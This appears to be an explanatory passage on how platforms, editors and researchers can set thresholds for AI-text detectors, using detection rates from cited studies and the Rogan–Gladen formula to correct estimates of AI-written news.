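A platform that wants to remove newsbots should judge whole sites rather than single articles. It can then use a very strict threshold for each article, because it can miss a third of a site's AI articles and still identify the site. Hanley and Durumeric's detector caught 64% of AI-rewritten news at a 1% false positive rate. If the platform checked 100 articles from each site, the detector would flag about 64 on a newsbot that rewrites other outlets' stories and about one on a typical human-written site.

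Any site with at least 30 flagged articles could go to a human reviewer. This rule would also have selected OpenSecrets, where the same detector flagged 42.5% of the articles published before ChatGPT. If a site has an archive from before 2020, the reviewer can run the detector on that too. A similar share of flags would suggest that the site's style or template is causing them. The reviewer also needs to check whether people edit the articles, because a real newspaper might publish a lot of AI text that its staff have reviewed.

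An editor who screens submissions needs a detector with a very low false positive rate on individual articles, such as 0.1%, measured on earlier work by the newspaper's own contributors. Suppose the newspaper receives 2,000 submissions a year, of which 100 are AI-written, and the detector catches only 30 of those because most are rewritten drafts. It would also flag about two human-written submissions, so about 94% of its flags would be right, and the editor would have good reason to ask questions about a flagged article. But 70 of the 1,968 submissions it cleared, or 3.6%, would still be AI-written, compared with 5% before the check, so the editor would learn very little from a "human" label.

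The editor also has to decide whether "mixed" labels count. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" labels and accepted labels with lower confidence. A newspaper that allows AI editing has little reason to risk the extra false positives. One that bans all AI use may want to see "mixed" labels, but it should measure their error rate separately and require more evidence before acting on them.

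A researcher estimating how much news is AI-written can accept more false positives, provided that their rate is known. The Rogan–Gladen correction, a standard formula from medical testing, adjusts for both kinds of error:

estimated AI share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

Pangram flagged 9.1% of newspaper articles. Assuming a false positive rate of 0.10% and recall of 97%, the estimated share of articles that are AI-generated is 9.3%. If recall is only 70%, the estimate rises to 12.9%, and if it is 50%, to 18%. Varying the false positive rate between 0.04% and 0.23% changes the first estimate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Researchers should therefore put most effort into measuring recall on realistic articles, and choose a threshold that keeps recall well above the false positive rate rather than the strictest one.

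Recall must be measured on texts that the detector did not train on. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, removing the open Pangram model's training texts from the test lowered its recall from 90% to 73%. Using the higher figure would have made the estimate of AI text on the web about a fifth too low.

False positives matter more for the three national papers, where Pangram flagged only 0.71% of articles. With recall at 97%, the same range of false positive rates gives estimates of the AI-generated share from 0.5% to 0.7%. A researcher comparing those papers with local ones would need old articles from both to measure their false positive rates.
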